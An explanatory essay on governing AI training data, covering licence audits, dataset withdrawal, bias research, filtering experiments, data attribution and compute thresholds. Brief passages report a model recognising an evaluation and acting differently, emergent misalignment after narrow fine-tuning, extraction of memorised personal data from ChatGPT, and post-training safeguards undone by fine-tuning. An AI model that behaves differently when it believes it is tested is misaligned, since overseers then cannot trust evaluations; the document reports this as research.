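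Even a correctly copied licence may mislead, because the websites behind a dataset have their own terms. The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), found that 25% of text datasets had non-commercial licences. It also found that the sources' terms were inconsistent with the dataset's licence for 79% of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and for 55% of speech and 65% of video, measured in hours. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, conclude that nobody can judge a dataset's legal risk from its licence alone. They think tracing its history is too laborious for lawyers and propose using AI agents.

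Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. One model that compares the meanings of sentences is labelled with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, and 1,656 applications use it. But nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three have licences that require derivatives to keep the same terms.

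They also found that, in chains where all three items had a licence, permissive licences carried over from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each type of restrictive licence did so less than 7% of the time. The same team's earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that only 20.7% of non-commercial dataset licences carried over to the models.

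These figures overstate the number of breaches. The audits compared labels and did not check what people did with the software. An application's label may cover only the developer's own code, and the developer may still respect the model's terms. The audits also covered only models whose makers declare their training data, 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

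A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked, so the problem should be easier to reduce. ImageNet's contest version, one of the most widely used of these datasets, had no recognised licence in the audit, although ImageNet's terms of access permit only non-commercial research. Correcting the entries for a few such datasets would warn many developers. It would not help with Books3, whose creators had no rights to pass on.

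### Announcing a withdrawal

Luccioni and colleagues compared how creators withdrew all or part of six datasets. The websites for DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and HRT Transgender gave no explanation. MegaFace, a face dataset built from Flickr photographs, closed with a notice that it had met its goals, shortly after a newspaper investigation suggested that the dataset might violate an Illinois privacy law. Only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies.

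Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard procedure for withdrawing datasets, which they call deprecation. The creators would publish a report explaining why they are withdrawing the dataset and whom it could harm. The report would also cover how they will end access, whom they will notify and which derivatives have the same fault. It would include a timetable, a way to appeal, and rules for anyone who still needs the data as historical or legal evidence. The dataset would have a permanent identifier, and a central public register would record its status. Conferences would then require authors to confirm that they have not used deprecated data.

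In an invented example, a laboratory withdraws FaceFeels, a dataset of six million face pictures for detecting emotions. It emails everyone who downloaded the pictures, which it can do because it limited downloads to people with university email addresses and kept a list. It also asks a second website to delete its copy and post a notice.

Evidence for the procedure is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Tiny Images had the clearest notice of the six, but Luccioni and colleagues report that people still shared and used it. They also note that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, smaller datasets drawn from Tiny Images, remained in use without any systematic review. That may be harmless for CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are all animals and vehicles, but researchers can't know this unless somebody checks. A report that covers derivatives would at least raise the question of whether they are harmful.

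Scientific journals have retracted papers for decades, which gives some idea of what a notice can do. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The index marked 392 of them as retracted, but later work had cited 212 of them (53%) a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may be critical, but the researchers could not reliably determine how many. They also estimated that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,229 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

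Even an accurate central register of withdrawn datasets can fail to reach people who work from copies. A check at publication looks more promising because authors cannot miss it. But a company can train a product on withdrawn data without publishing a paper, so the check would cover only research.

Sometimes the creators have moved on and nobody remains to announce a withdrawal. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that in such cases government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations publish lists of benchmarks that people should stop using. It asks these bodies to be especially open about their reasons, because their motives may differ from the creators'. An industry group might want to discredit a test on which its members' products do badly.

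### Controlling who gets the data

Creators can also decide who gets a dataset. Peng and colleagues suggest that users should at least agree to terms before downloading, and that creators of riskier datasets should review each request. Duke's ethics board had required that DukeMTMC be shared only on request. When the public website closed, a university vice president said, "We have no way of knowing how it was used". With a list of recipients, the university could have asked them to delete their copies, although it could not have checked that they did.

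Terms that a researcher accepts before downloading a dataset do not automatically bind a company that later downloads the researcher's model. Peng and colleagues examined 12 repositories of models trained on ImageNet and found that only three restricted commercial use. None of this evidence compares similar datasets with and without access controls, so it is unknown how much misuse such controls prevent.

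Access controls also weaken accountability, because a creator who decides on each request can refuse a critic. One solution would be to have an independent body decide on requests from auditors.

### Institutions as stewards

Stewardship means looking after a dataset after its release, which includes tracking how people use it, correcting errors and withdrawing it if necessary. Individual research groups are poorly placed to do this for decades. Peng and colleagues looked for 38 face datasets and derivatives. They could not find three of them, and none was in a shared data repository or had a permanent identifier. In 42 of 446 papers, they could not tell which dataset the authors had used, often because the authors had confused an original with its derivatives. This confusion also makes it impossible for reviewers to enforce a rule against using a particular dataset.

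Arvind Narayanan described what an institution could do in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. The resource was then a proposal to give American academics shared computing power and data. Narayanan suggested that it give each dataset an identifier, offer standard licences, and pass on creators' warnings to users. He also suggested that it review any plan to release a derived dataset or a trained model, since this amounts to publishing the data again. People could take complaints to the institution instead of relying on journalists and public outcry.

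These are sensible proposals, but Narayanan did not have a working example to test them on. Hosting alone does not achieve much. Jewitt and colleagues report that 74.7% of the datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence label. They suggest that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a model's training data next to the model's own, and warn users when the two conflict. This would cost the platforms less than reviewing every dataset, because they already hold much of the information they would need. But it depends on model makers declaring their training data, and most do not.

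### Licences that cover trained models

Creators can state in the licence whether its limits apply to models trained on the data, so that users cannot claim the terms were unclear. Peng and colleagues recommend this and cite the Montreal Data License, which was designed for the purpose. Creators can also forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, instead of relying on a vague ban on commercial use.

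Some companies do respect such limits. Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2, a model that helps software search text, is available for non-commercial use only. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) quotes a company representative explaining that Nvidia could not release it as a commercial model because it had trained it on non-commercial datasets. Nvidia still sells other models to commercial customers.

Most developers who build on restricted models and datasets do not pass the restrictions on. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence prohibits certain harmful uses, and declared a licence of their own. Of these, 314 did not carry StarCoder's restrictions over in their licence labels. None of the 89 models built on Wukong100m, a dataset whose licence prohibits commercial use, kept that restriction. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance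 to use contracts or controlled access as well as licences. Under a contract, the creator at least knows who agreed to the terms and can take action against them.

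## Testing whether the harm comes from the data

Licences, withdrawal notices and access controls can prevent harm only where the data help to cause it, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. The best-known argument began in June 2020 over PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one.

Given a blurred photograph of a face, PULSE searches an image generator called StyleGAN for an invented face that would match the photograph if it were blurred too. It cannot recover the original face, because the blurred picture no longer contains it. When a Twitter user gave it a blurred photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man, and VentureBeat reported that it did the same with Muhammad Ali. The generator had been trained on Flickr portraits, mostly of white people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems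 are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The online AI magazine The Gradient collected the exchange, including the computer scientist Charles Isbell's objection that LeCun's framing "moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm". LeCun answered that he had been talking about this one system, and listed other causes of bias, including a model's training goal and how people deploy it. But he still thought data was the main cause in modern systems, because developers now feed raw pixels to a general-purpose network instead of designing features by hand.

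Each side had some evidence. PULSE's creators also suspected the training data. But The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) describes how the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same blurred photograph and generator by changing only the random points where the search started. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, the creators later trained on a more diverse dataset, and accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. That dataset may not have been balanced either, so the remaining spread doesn't show who was right. LeCun preferred to make each category of face equally frequent during training, which whoever trains the model can do without the dataset creator's help.

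### Where a bias sits and who is responsible

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates two questions that were confused in this argument: where in a system a bias is, and who is responsible for it. Bias can enter when people choose a problem, collect data, design an algorithm, build a model or use it. Finding bias in the data doesn't show whether the people who collected the data behaved badly. For example, face datasets may lack variety partly because of who gets to study computer science and where the laboratories are, and a single researcher has little control over either.

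A fault in the data also does not clear the people who trained a model on it. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding". That criticism of PULSE's team holds even if LeCun was right about the cause. Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is missing a risk one should have noticed.

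The title of Stinson's paper comes from a protest over a harm that the data probably did not cause. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and officials used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The model drew heavily on each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever got the top grade, A*, nobody there could get it that year. The adjustment tended to help pupils at private schools and hurt those at state schools in poor areas. The records covered every school, and Stinson thinks they were arguably less biased than the teachers' grades. The injustice came from using a school's history to limit an individual pupil's grade.

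In another of Stinson's cases, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes alphabetically and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Correcting the list of names would not have prevented the delay.

### Police records that favour the people police target

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that biased data can sometimes produce a model with the opposite bias, contrary to the common saying "bias in, bias out". Their main example is a model trained on records of police searches to predict who is carrying contraband.

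In their model, an officer sees some things that go into the record, such as the time and place, and other things that don't, such as how nervous the person seems. From all of this the officer estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband, and searches if

chance of contraband ≥ c − τR

Here c is the cost of a search relative to the value of finding something, R is 1 if the person is Black and 0 if they are white, and τ is the officer's bias. A larger τ means the officer searches Black people on weaker grounds. The analyst who later trains the model learns whether someone had contraband only if an officer searched them.

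In the first theorem, a model predicts contraband from these searches. As τ rises, its estimates for Black people fall or stay the same, while its estimates for white people don't change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the second theorem, a model predicts whether an officer would search someone. As τ rises, its estimates for Black people rise or stay the same, so the model inherits the bias.

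Suppose that people in one half of a group each have a 0.6 chance of carrying contraband, and people in the other half each have a 0.2 chance. Police can tell from someone's behaviour which half they are in, but don't write it down. Unbiased police search anyone whose chance is above 0.5, so they search only the first half and find contraband in 60% of searches. Biased police search everyone and find it in 40%. Because the records don't show which half someone is in, a model gives everyone in the group the same estimate: 0.6 if it trained on the unbiased officers' records, and 0.4 if it trained on the biased officers' records.

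| What the model predicts | Trained on unbiased officers' records | Trained on biased officers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people police searched | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Whether police would search the person | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Contraband, counting everyone unsearched as having none | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The group's true rate is 0.4, so a model trained on the biased officers' records gets it right. The unbiased officers searched only people they had good reason to suspect, and a model trained on their records without those reasons treats the whole group as being as suspicious as the people searched. If a police department searched everybody the model rated above 0.5, it would search the whole group using the model trained on the unbiased officers' records, and nobody in the group using the other model.

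The last row of the table shows a third option, which also inherits the bias. An analyst might use it to keep the records of people whom nobody searched. Rambachan and Roth note that this practice is common in some medical applications.

The argument also covers decisions that leave fewer records of a disadvantaged group. If a manager demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the few who get hired will be unusually good. A model that predicts performance from past hires will then rate Black applicants more highly than it would if the manager had been fair.

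Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. Using only the stops that led to a search, they simulated more and less biased officers by choosing which searches to treat as if they had never happened. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information the analyst couldn't see. As the simulated officers became more biased, the model that predicted contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two models put more.

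The simulated officers followed the theory's own rule, so we can't learn from the exercise whether real officers do. The theory also assumes that officers record contraband honestly. If they plant evidence on Black people or ignore it on white people, the label is biased and the first theorem no longer applies. The effect can also go the other way if the model has no access to race and race can't be inferred from the other information. Reversal also doesn't help people whom biased officers have already searched on weak grounds.

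The same prejudiced records can push a model in either direction, depending on which people and which label the dataset's creator picks. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study of hospital software, the choice of label also determined how much the model disadvantaged Black patients. So knowing that a dataset came from biased people is not enough to predict what a model trained on it will do.

### Models that exaggerate their data

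A model can also be more biased than its data, which researchers call bias amplification. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary set of 80 photographs in which 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. A model that has to recognise painting may learn to treat the presence of a woman as a clue.

For two groups and one activity, their measure comes to

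amplification = ½ [(ŵ − w) − (m̂ − m)]

where w and m are the shares of women and men who really are painting, and ŵ and m̂ are the shares that the model labels as painting. In the example w is 0.75 and m is 0.25. If the model finds painting in 90% of the pictures of women and 10% of the pictures of men, amplification is ½ (0.15 + 0.15), or 0.15. A score of zero means the model is exactly as lopsided as the data, and a negative score means it is less so. Amplification consists of mistakes, so a perfectly accurate model has none.

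Wang and Russakovsky conclude that amplification "cannot be solely attributed to the dataset". They also rechecked an earlier study of photographs of people with everyday objects, in which the model had labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. They moved the cut-off so that the two figures matched, without changing the training data or retraining the model. This reduced amplification, as the earlier study measured it, from 0.040 to 0.001.

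Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, ran controlled experiments to find out when bias amplification happens. They took standard collections of small pictures and randomly sorted the types of object into a "positive" and a "negative" class for a model to tell apart. Then they created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, which a model can spot easily. They inverted positive pictures at a rate of ½ − ε and negative ones at ½ + ε. With ε at 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the class. They repeated the experiments with 20 different random sortings.

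When ε was zero, the data had no bias and the models showed none. When the clue was partly reliable, models relied on it more than the data justified. How much more depended on the developer's choices. Very small networks amplified the bias a lot, probably because they could learn only the easy clue, and very large ones amplified it more than medium-sized ones. Amplification was strongest early in training, so a developer who stops early to save money may ship a more biased model. The setting that minimised amplification differed from the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy can miss it.

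Hall and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the task by blending two pictures into one, so that the group was easier or harder to see than the class. Models amplified the bias when the group was easier to see and dampened it when the class was. They could therefore amplify bias in photographs of people if a person's apparent sex or skin colour is easier to make out than what they are doing.

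These tests used two classes, two groups and small images, and Hall and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to language models. Removing amplification also doesn't make a system fair. A hiring model trained on discriminatory decisions has zero amplification if it discriminates exactly as much as the managers who made those decisions.

Balanced data may not prevent bias amplification either. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses simple linear models and defines the term differently, comparing the gap in error between two groups when they share a model with the gap when each has its own. The shared model can have the larger gap even when the groups are the same size, and how large that gap is depends on the model's size and how long it trains.

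### Four hundred programmers

Another possibility is that the fault lies with programmers, who are mostly men and mostly white or Asian, and who may build their prejudices into their code. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared this explanation with the explanation that the data are biased, using a randomised experiment. About 400 people who could build machine learning models took part, most of them from a university bootcamp and 60 of them freelancers hired online. Each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the sort of facts that appear in a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people. The researchers could check the resulting 8.2 million predictions against real scores from an international survey of adult skills.

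The researchers randomly put the programmers into four groups. One got training data with realistic gaps in who was included, and another got data without those gaps. The other two got the data with gaps and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also got a plain-language guide to correcting for the gaps. The 20,000 people included pairs who were identical except for gender, so any difference between a pair's predicted scores had to come from gender.

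Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Female programmers, programmers from minorities and those who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote code that was no less biased than anyone else's. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because programmers who had it worked longer on the task and responded more to bonuses.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. The technical guide helped programmers who understood it, but most didn't follow it, and their programs did worse than those of people who had received only the reminder. This is some evidence against the idea that creators can release flawed data with a warning and leave users to correct the flaws.

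The result is limited evidence about programmers because the researchers had already chosen the label. It was a good one, since a maths test measures maths ability fairly directly, so the programmers could not pick a bad label as the hospital software's designers did. How much of the bias comes from data also depends on how bad the data are and how well the programmers can compensate, and many of these programmers were near the start of their careers. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

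Diversity among programmers still helped in one respect. Averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions, while averaging two men's programs helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Changing the training text and measuring the result

The most direct test is to train similar models on different data and compare them. This used to be too expensive for most researchers to do with language models, but in 2025 two groups did it with small ones.

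*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can be kept from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data. For others, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, used for the last stage of training, a second program checked the documents flagged by the list and restored those it judged harmless.

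The researchers measured knowledge with an existing multiple-choice test on related but less dangerous facts. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately instead of showing the options side by side. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

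The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens on the subject to teach them what they had missed. The models still did poorly, while the best alternative safeguards, added after pretraining, failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing used for training, which weakens the excuse that a dataset of this size is too large to screen.

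Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for instance through a web search. The test covered only factual knowledge, which is part of what someone would need to do harm. The researchers also tried mixing in AI-written documents with false biology, but found no convincing evidence that this worked better than filtering alone.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a result that seems to point the other way. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, the dataset with the bad-word filter, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and trained on each mixture twice. They gave the models thousands of prompts and used software to rate the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100.

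With no further treatment, the model that got 10% of its training text from 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but after almost any attempt to make the models politer, it was less toxic than the clean one.

| What the researchers did after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned it on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
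| Trained it on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weakly steered its internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushing the model away from it as it writes. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on a lot of toxic text represents it more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. They found some evidence for this, since simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan.

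The benefit peaked at around 10% and shrank after that, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Strong steering lowered toxicity much further but made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. The toxicity ratings are another weak point, because such software is biased against mentions of gay people.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had earlier found a smaller version of the same trade-off. Removing the most toxic 9% or so of a large text dataset made the model produce 18% less toxic text by a combined measure, but also made it 1% worse at recognising toxicity.

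O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a model trained without them can't state it. Rudeness is a tendency that a model can learn from many ordinary texts, so removing the worst ones doesn't get rid of it. They call this speculation, and nobody has tested it directly by filtering both kinds of material from the same data and comparing the results. If they are right, filtering works well for keeping private or dangerous information out of a model but poorly for preventing rudeness.

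Li and colleagues' table makes responsibility harder to assign. Someone who releases a pretraining dataset containing a lot of abuse may help a careful developer and harm the users of a careless one. The creator can't know in advance which kind of developer will download it, but can at least report how much abuse it contains.

Fine-tuning data can have effects that are harder to foresee. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why this affects some questions much more than others. They could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question from its internal activity on that question before the narrow training. The outcome therefore depended on the starting model as well as the new data, so the same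 small dataset might affect one model much more than another. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly improved behaviour without making the model learn the narrow task less well.

By reading a fine-tuning dataset, a creator can see that the examples are bad. To learn how far the damage will spread, someone has to train a model on the data and ask it about subjects the data doesn't cover.

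### Tracing an output to a training example

Retraining shows the effect of a large block of data. Someone who has been harmed may also want to know which examples led to a particular output and who supplied them. Data attribution is the attempt to find this out.

The usual definition imagines taking one example away. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, write the influence of training example i on the answer to a new question as

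influence = f(x; β₋ᵢ) − f(x; β)

where f(x; β) is the model's output for the new question x, β is its parameters after training on everything, and β₋ᵢ is what the parameters would have been without example i. Take a very simple model that predicts the average salary in its data. If the salaries are 30, 30, 30, 30 and 80 thousand, it predicts 40. Without the last one it would predict 30, so that example has an influence of −10.

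Calculating exactly how removing each training example would change a model's output requires retraining the model once per example, which is impractical with billions of examples. A popular shortcut called TRAK trains the model only once. It assumes that the output changes linearly with small changes in the model's parameters, compresses the resulting numbers with a random projection, and estimates the effect of removing each example.

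Tong and colleagues worked out how much error each step of TRAK adds. The formula for removal is accurate, but the straight-line assumption and the compression can both cause large errors. TRAK's ranking of examples by influence can therefore differ a lot from the true ranking, though it reliably separates examples with a large influence from those with a small one. The main proofs assume that a model has fewer parameters than training examples, which isn't true of many neural networks.

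An investigator could reasonably use TRAK to pick out a few hundred training pictures to examine, but it would be a mistake to conclude from its scores that one company's dataset was 60% to blame for an output and another's 40%.

Even an exact measure of influence would be a poor guide to blame. Suppose a model answers by copying the closest picture in its data, which comes from two datasets that contain the same private photograph. Removing either copy leaves the other for the model to reproduce, so each has an influence of zero, even though removing both would keep the photograph from coming out. Scraped datasets such as CommonPool can hold many such copies.

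The calculation also needs the trained model and all its data, which outsiders seldom have. Even if an investigator finds the influential example, it may have passed through several derivative datasets, and its measured influence does not show who added it or whether that person was careless. An accurate medical photograph can have a large influence on a harmful output, and a creator may have had good reasons to include it.

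Removing examples is also the wrong test for many of these harms. The fault in the hospital software was its label, so the right test was to change the label and keep the same patients. When a model fails on darker-skinned women because the data included too few of them, measuring the effect of that shortage requires collecting more pictures of them and retraining the model.

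## Why critics say checking model outputs is not enough

Output evaluation means judging a model by what it produces, without examining its training data. A tester gives the model photographs, questions or job applications and counts the bad results. Legislators like the method. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would each set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

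Critics want output testing to continue but think somebody should examine the data as well. Some call this "data-centric governance", a phrase with two meanings. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, use it to mean regulating the data that a model gets, as do Hong and colleagues when they discuss CommonPool. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, use it to mean turning each requirement for a system, such as fairness, into a test dataset and running the system on it at every stage of its life. This second approach is a thorough form of output evaluation, and a company could follow it without examining any of its training data.

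### One dataset, many models

Hong and colleagues argue that dealing with a widely used dataset (the "root") may work better than dealing with the harms of each model (the "leaves") in turn. People downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, half a million times in October 2024 alone. If the curators had removed a passport scan before release, no model could have learned it from their dataset. Because they left such scans in, every developer has to check whether their own model reproduces them, and some won't.

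Fixing a dataset helps less after its release, because copies and derivatives stay in use, as DukeMTMC's did. Datasets also overlap. CommonPool and LAION-5B share much of their content because both come from Common Crawl, so deleting a link from one leaves it in the other.

A mistake in a dataset, like a correction, affects everyone who trains on it, as happened when a word list removed African American English from C4. Some faults are tendencies in the data, which a curator can't delete as they would a scan. Developers' choices also change how strongly a model picks up a bias in its data, so two developers who start from the same corrected dataset still have to test their own models.

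### Harms that need no output

Suppose a company trains an image generator on CommonPool and tests it with a million prompts, and the model never reproduces a passport. The company still holds copies of strangers' passports. Hong and colleagues point out that personal information in training data won't necessarily leak from a model, so passing such a test doesn't show what the company has stored. If hackers stole the files, the company might have a duty to warn the people in them but no practical way to reach them.

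The people in the data also never agreed to this use, and many could not have foreseen it. Hong and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for the 168 résumés they had matched to real people. It had records for 70 of them, most of which were online before 2022, and few people had heard of image generators before then.

This is the hardest of the critics' arguments to answer, because it doesn't require anyone to trace how the data affected a model's behaviour. Defenders of output testing concede the point if they reply that they never meant it to protect the people in the data. A better objection is about how much harm there is. Hong and colleagues found exposed documents but did not look for people who had suffered because of the dataset. Someone who reads a stranger's medical records has intruded even if they never act on them, but it is less clear that copying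 the records with a script is an intrusion if nobody looks at them. Copying abuse images is clearly harmful, since each copy wrongs the victim again.

### Tests are datasets too

A test finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for. McGregor and Hostetler illustrate this with an imaginary company, N-Corp, that wants its product to treat groups equally. The company's checkers confirm that the product doesn't take sensitive personal characteristics as input. But the product uses people's location, which correlates with those characteristics, and it treats groups unequally.

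The check that failed in that case was of inputs. N-Corp's rival, G-Corp, collects test examples for each group and compares error rates, which would have exposed the problem. The case therefore supports better output tests, provided that someone builds the right dataset for them.

That person is also a dataset creator, and can include too few people from some groups, as the creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild did. McGregor and Hostetler describe other problems that especially affect test data. If engineers see the test examples, or just compare many versions of a model by their scores, they gradually fit the product to the test, and the score overstates how well the product will work. McGregor and Hostetler therefore want a separate team to keep the examples secret. Test data also goes out of date, so a photo app can keep its high score on pictures from old phones while it fails on pictures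 from new ones.

They also describe a "data paradox". The most realistic test data comes from a product in use, but a company can't responsibly release a product before testing it. They suggest starting small. In their example, G-Corp has data from one country, so it sells there and runs pilots in 29 others, while N-Corp launches in all 30 and has to recall the product.

Keeping a test's examples secret keeps its results trustworthy, but it also makes the test's creators harder to hold to account, because outsiders can't see whom the examples leave out. McGregor and Hostetler suggest independent evaluation authorities modeled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894.

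Language models are also hard to check because their behaviour can change when they identify a situation as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model treated a conflict between its grader's preferences and its users' as a test, and then wrote the code that users would prefer. The researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Reading the training data wouldn't have revealed the behaviour either, so the example counts against output tests but doesn't support data audits.

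### What a patch leaves behind

Developers who discover a bad output usually train the model a little more or filter its replies. Critics object that neither fix removes what the model learned. Gupta and colleagues cite researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce training text containing the personal details of dozens of people, although OpenAI had already trained it to behave as a helpful assistant. They also note that models are more likely to memorise unusual examples and duplicated ones. Passport scans and abuse images are unusual, and CommonPool's curators left duplicates in, so a model may be especially likely to memorise the items people least want it to keep.

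Safeguards added after pretraining held up poorly in the experiment on dangerous biology, but corrections reduced rudeness in the experiment with 4chan posts. Such fixes therefore seem to work better for rudeness than for factual knowledge.

Correcting the data can also leave problems behind. CommonPool's curators trained models on pictures with blurred faces, and those models still guessed people's race and gender much better than chance. The face detector may have missed some faces, or the rest of the picture may reveal race and gender. Gupta and colleagues describe a related problem they call derivation. A system given introductory physics and chemistry textbooks might work out how to build a toy rocket, but a filter for rocket instructions would let both books through.

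### Small models and computing thresholds

Some laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training to select models for scrutiny before anyone tests them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Gupta and colleagues argue that such rules miss small models trained on the right data.

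The paper compares published results and involved no new model training. One comparison uses RefCOCO, a benchmark in which a model has to outline the object that a phrase describes. The score is the area where the model's outline overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover, as a percentage averaged over the pictures. Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4, while UniLSeg, with 170 million, scored 81.7. (A caption in the paper gives the gap as 9.4 points instead of 8.3.) On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, larger open language models did not always beat smaller ones. On ImageNet, researchers raised the best accuracy among comparable models from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while cutting computation by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations.

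These comparisons prove less than Gupta and colleagues want. The ImageNet figures measure the computation needed to classify one picture with a finished model, while the laws count every operation in training. UniLSeg specialises in outlining objects and PaliGemma is a general model, so they differ in design as well as data. Gupta and colleagues mention a more relevant case only briefly. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 was well behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at answering questions until researchers fine-tuned it, without changing its size, to use retrieved documents, after which it did better.

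The biology experiment isolates the data better still. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² floating-point operations, less than a four-hundredth of the EU threshold. The filtered and unfiltered models needed about the same amount of computing, so a rule based on computing would treat them alike, even though only the unfiltered one learned the biology.

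Neither model was likely to be dangerous, though. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that thresholds work only if models trained below them stay harmless. Gupta and colleagues show that small models can be very good at narrow tasks, but they do not show that one could cause a catastrophe.

The EU threshold is still in force, and enforcement of most of the law began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California's uses the same figure as the revoked order, 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing regimes base duties on the computing used in training, and none on the computing used afterwards.

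European governments have the opposite complaint to Gupta and colleagues: they think the threshold covers too many models. France and Germany pushed to raise it, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the European Commission had not committed to a change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train leading systems doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in about 20 months. Raising the threshold would spare companies some work but let more models avoid scrutiny.

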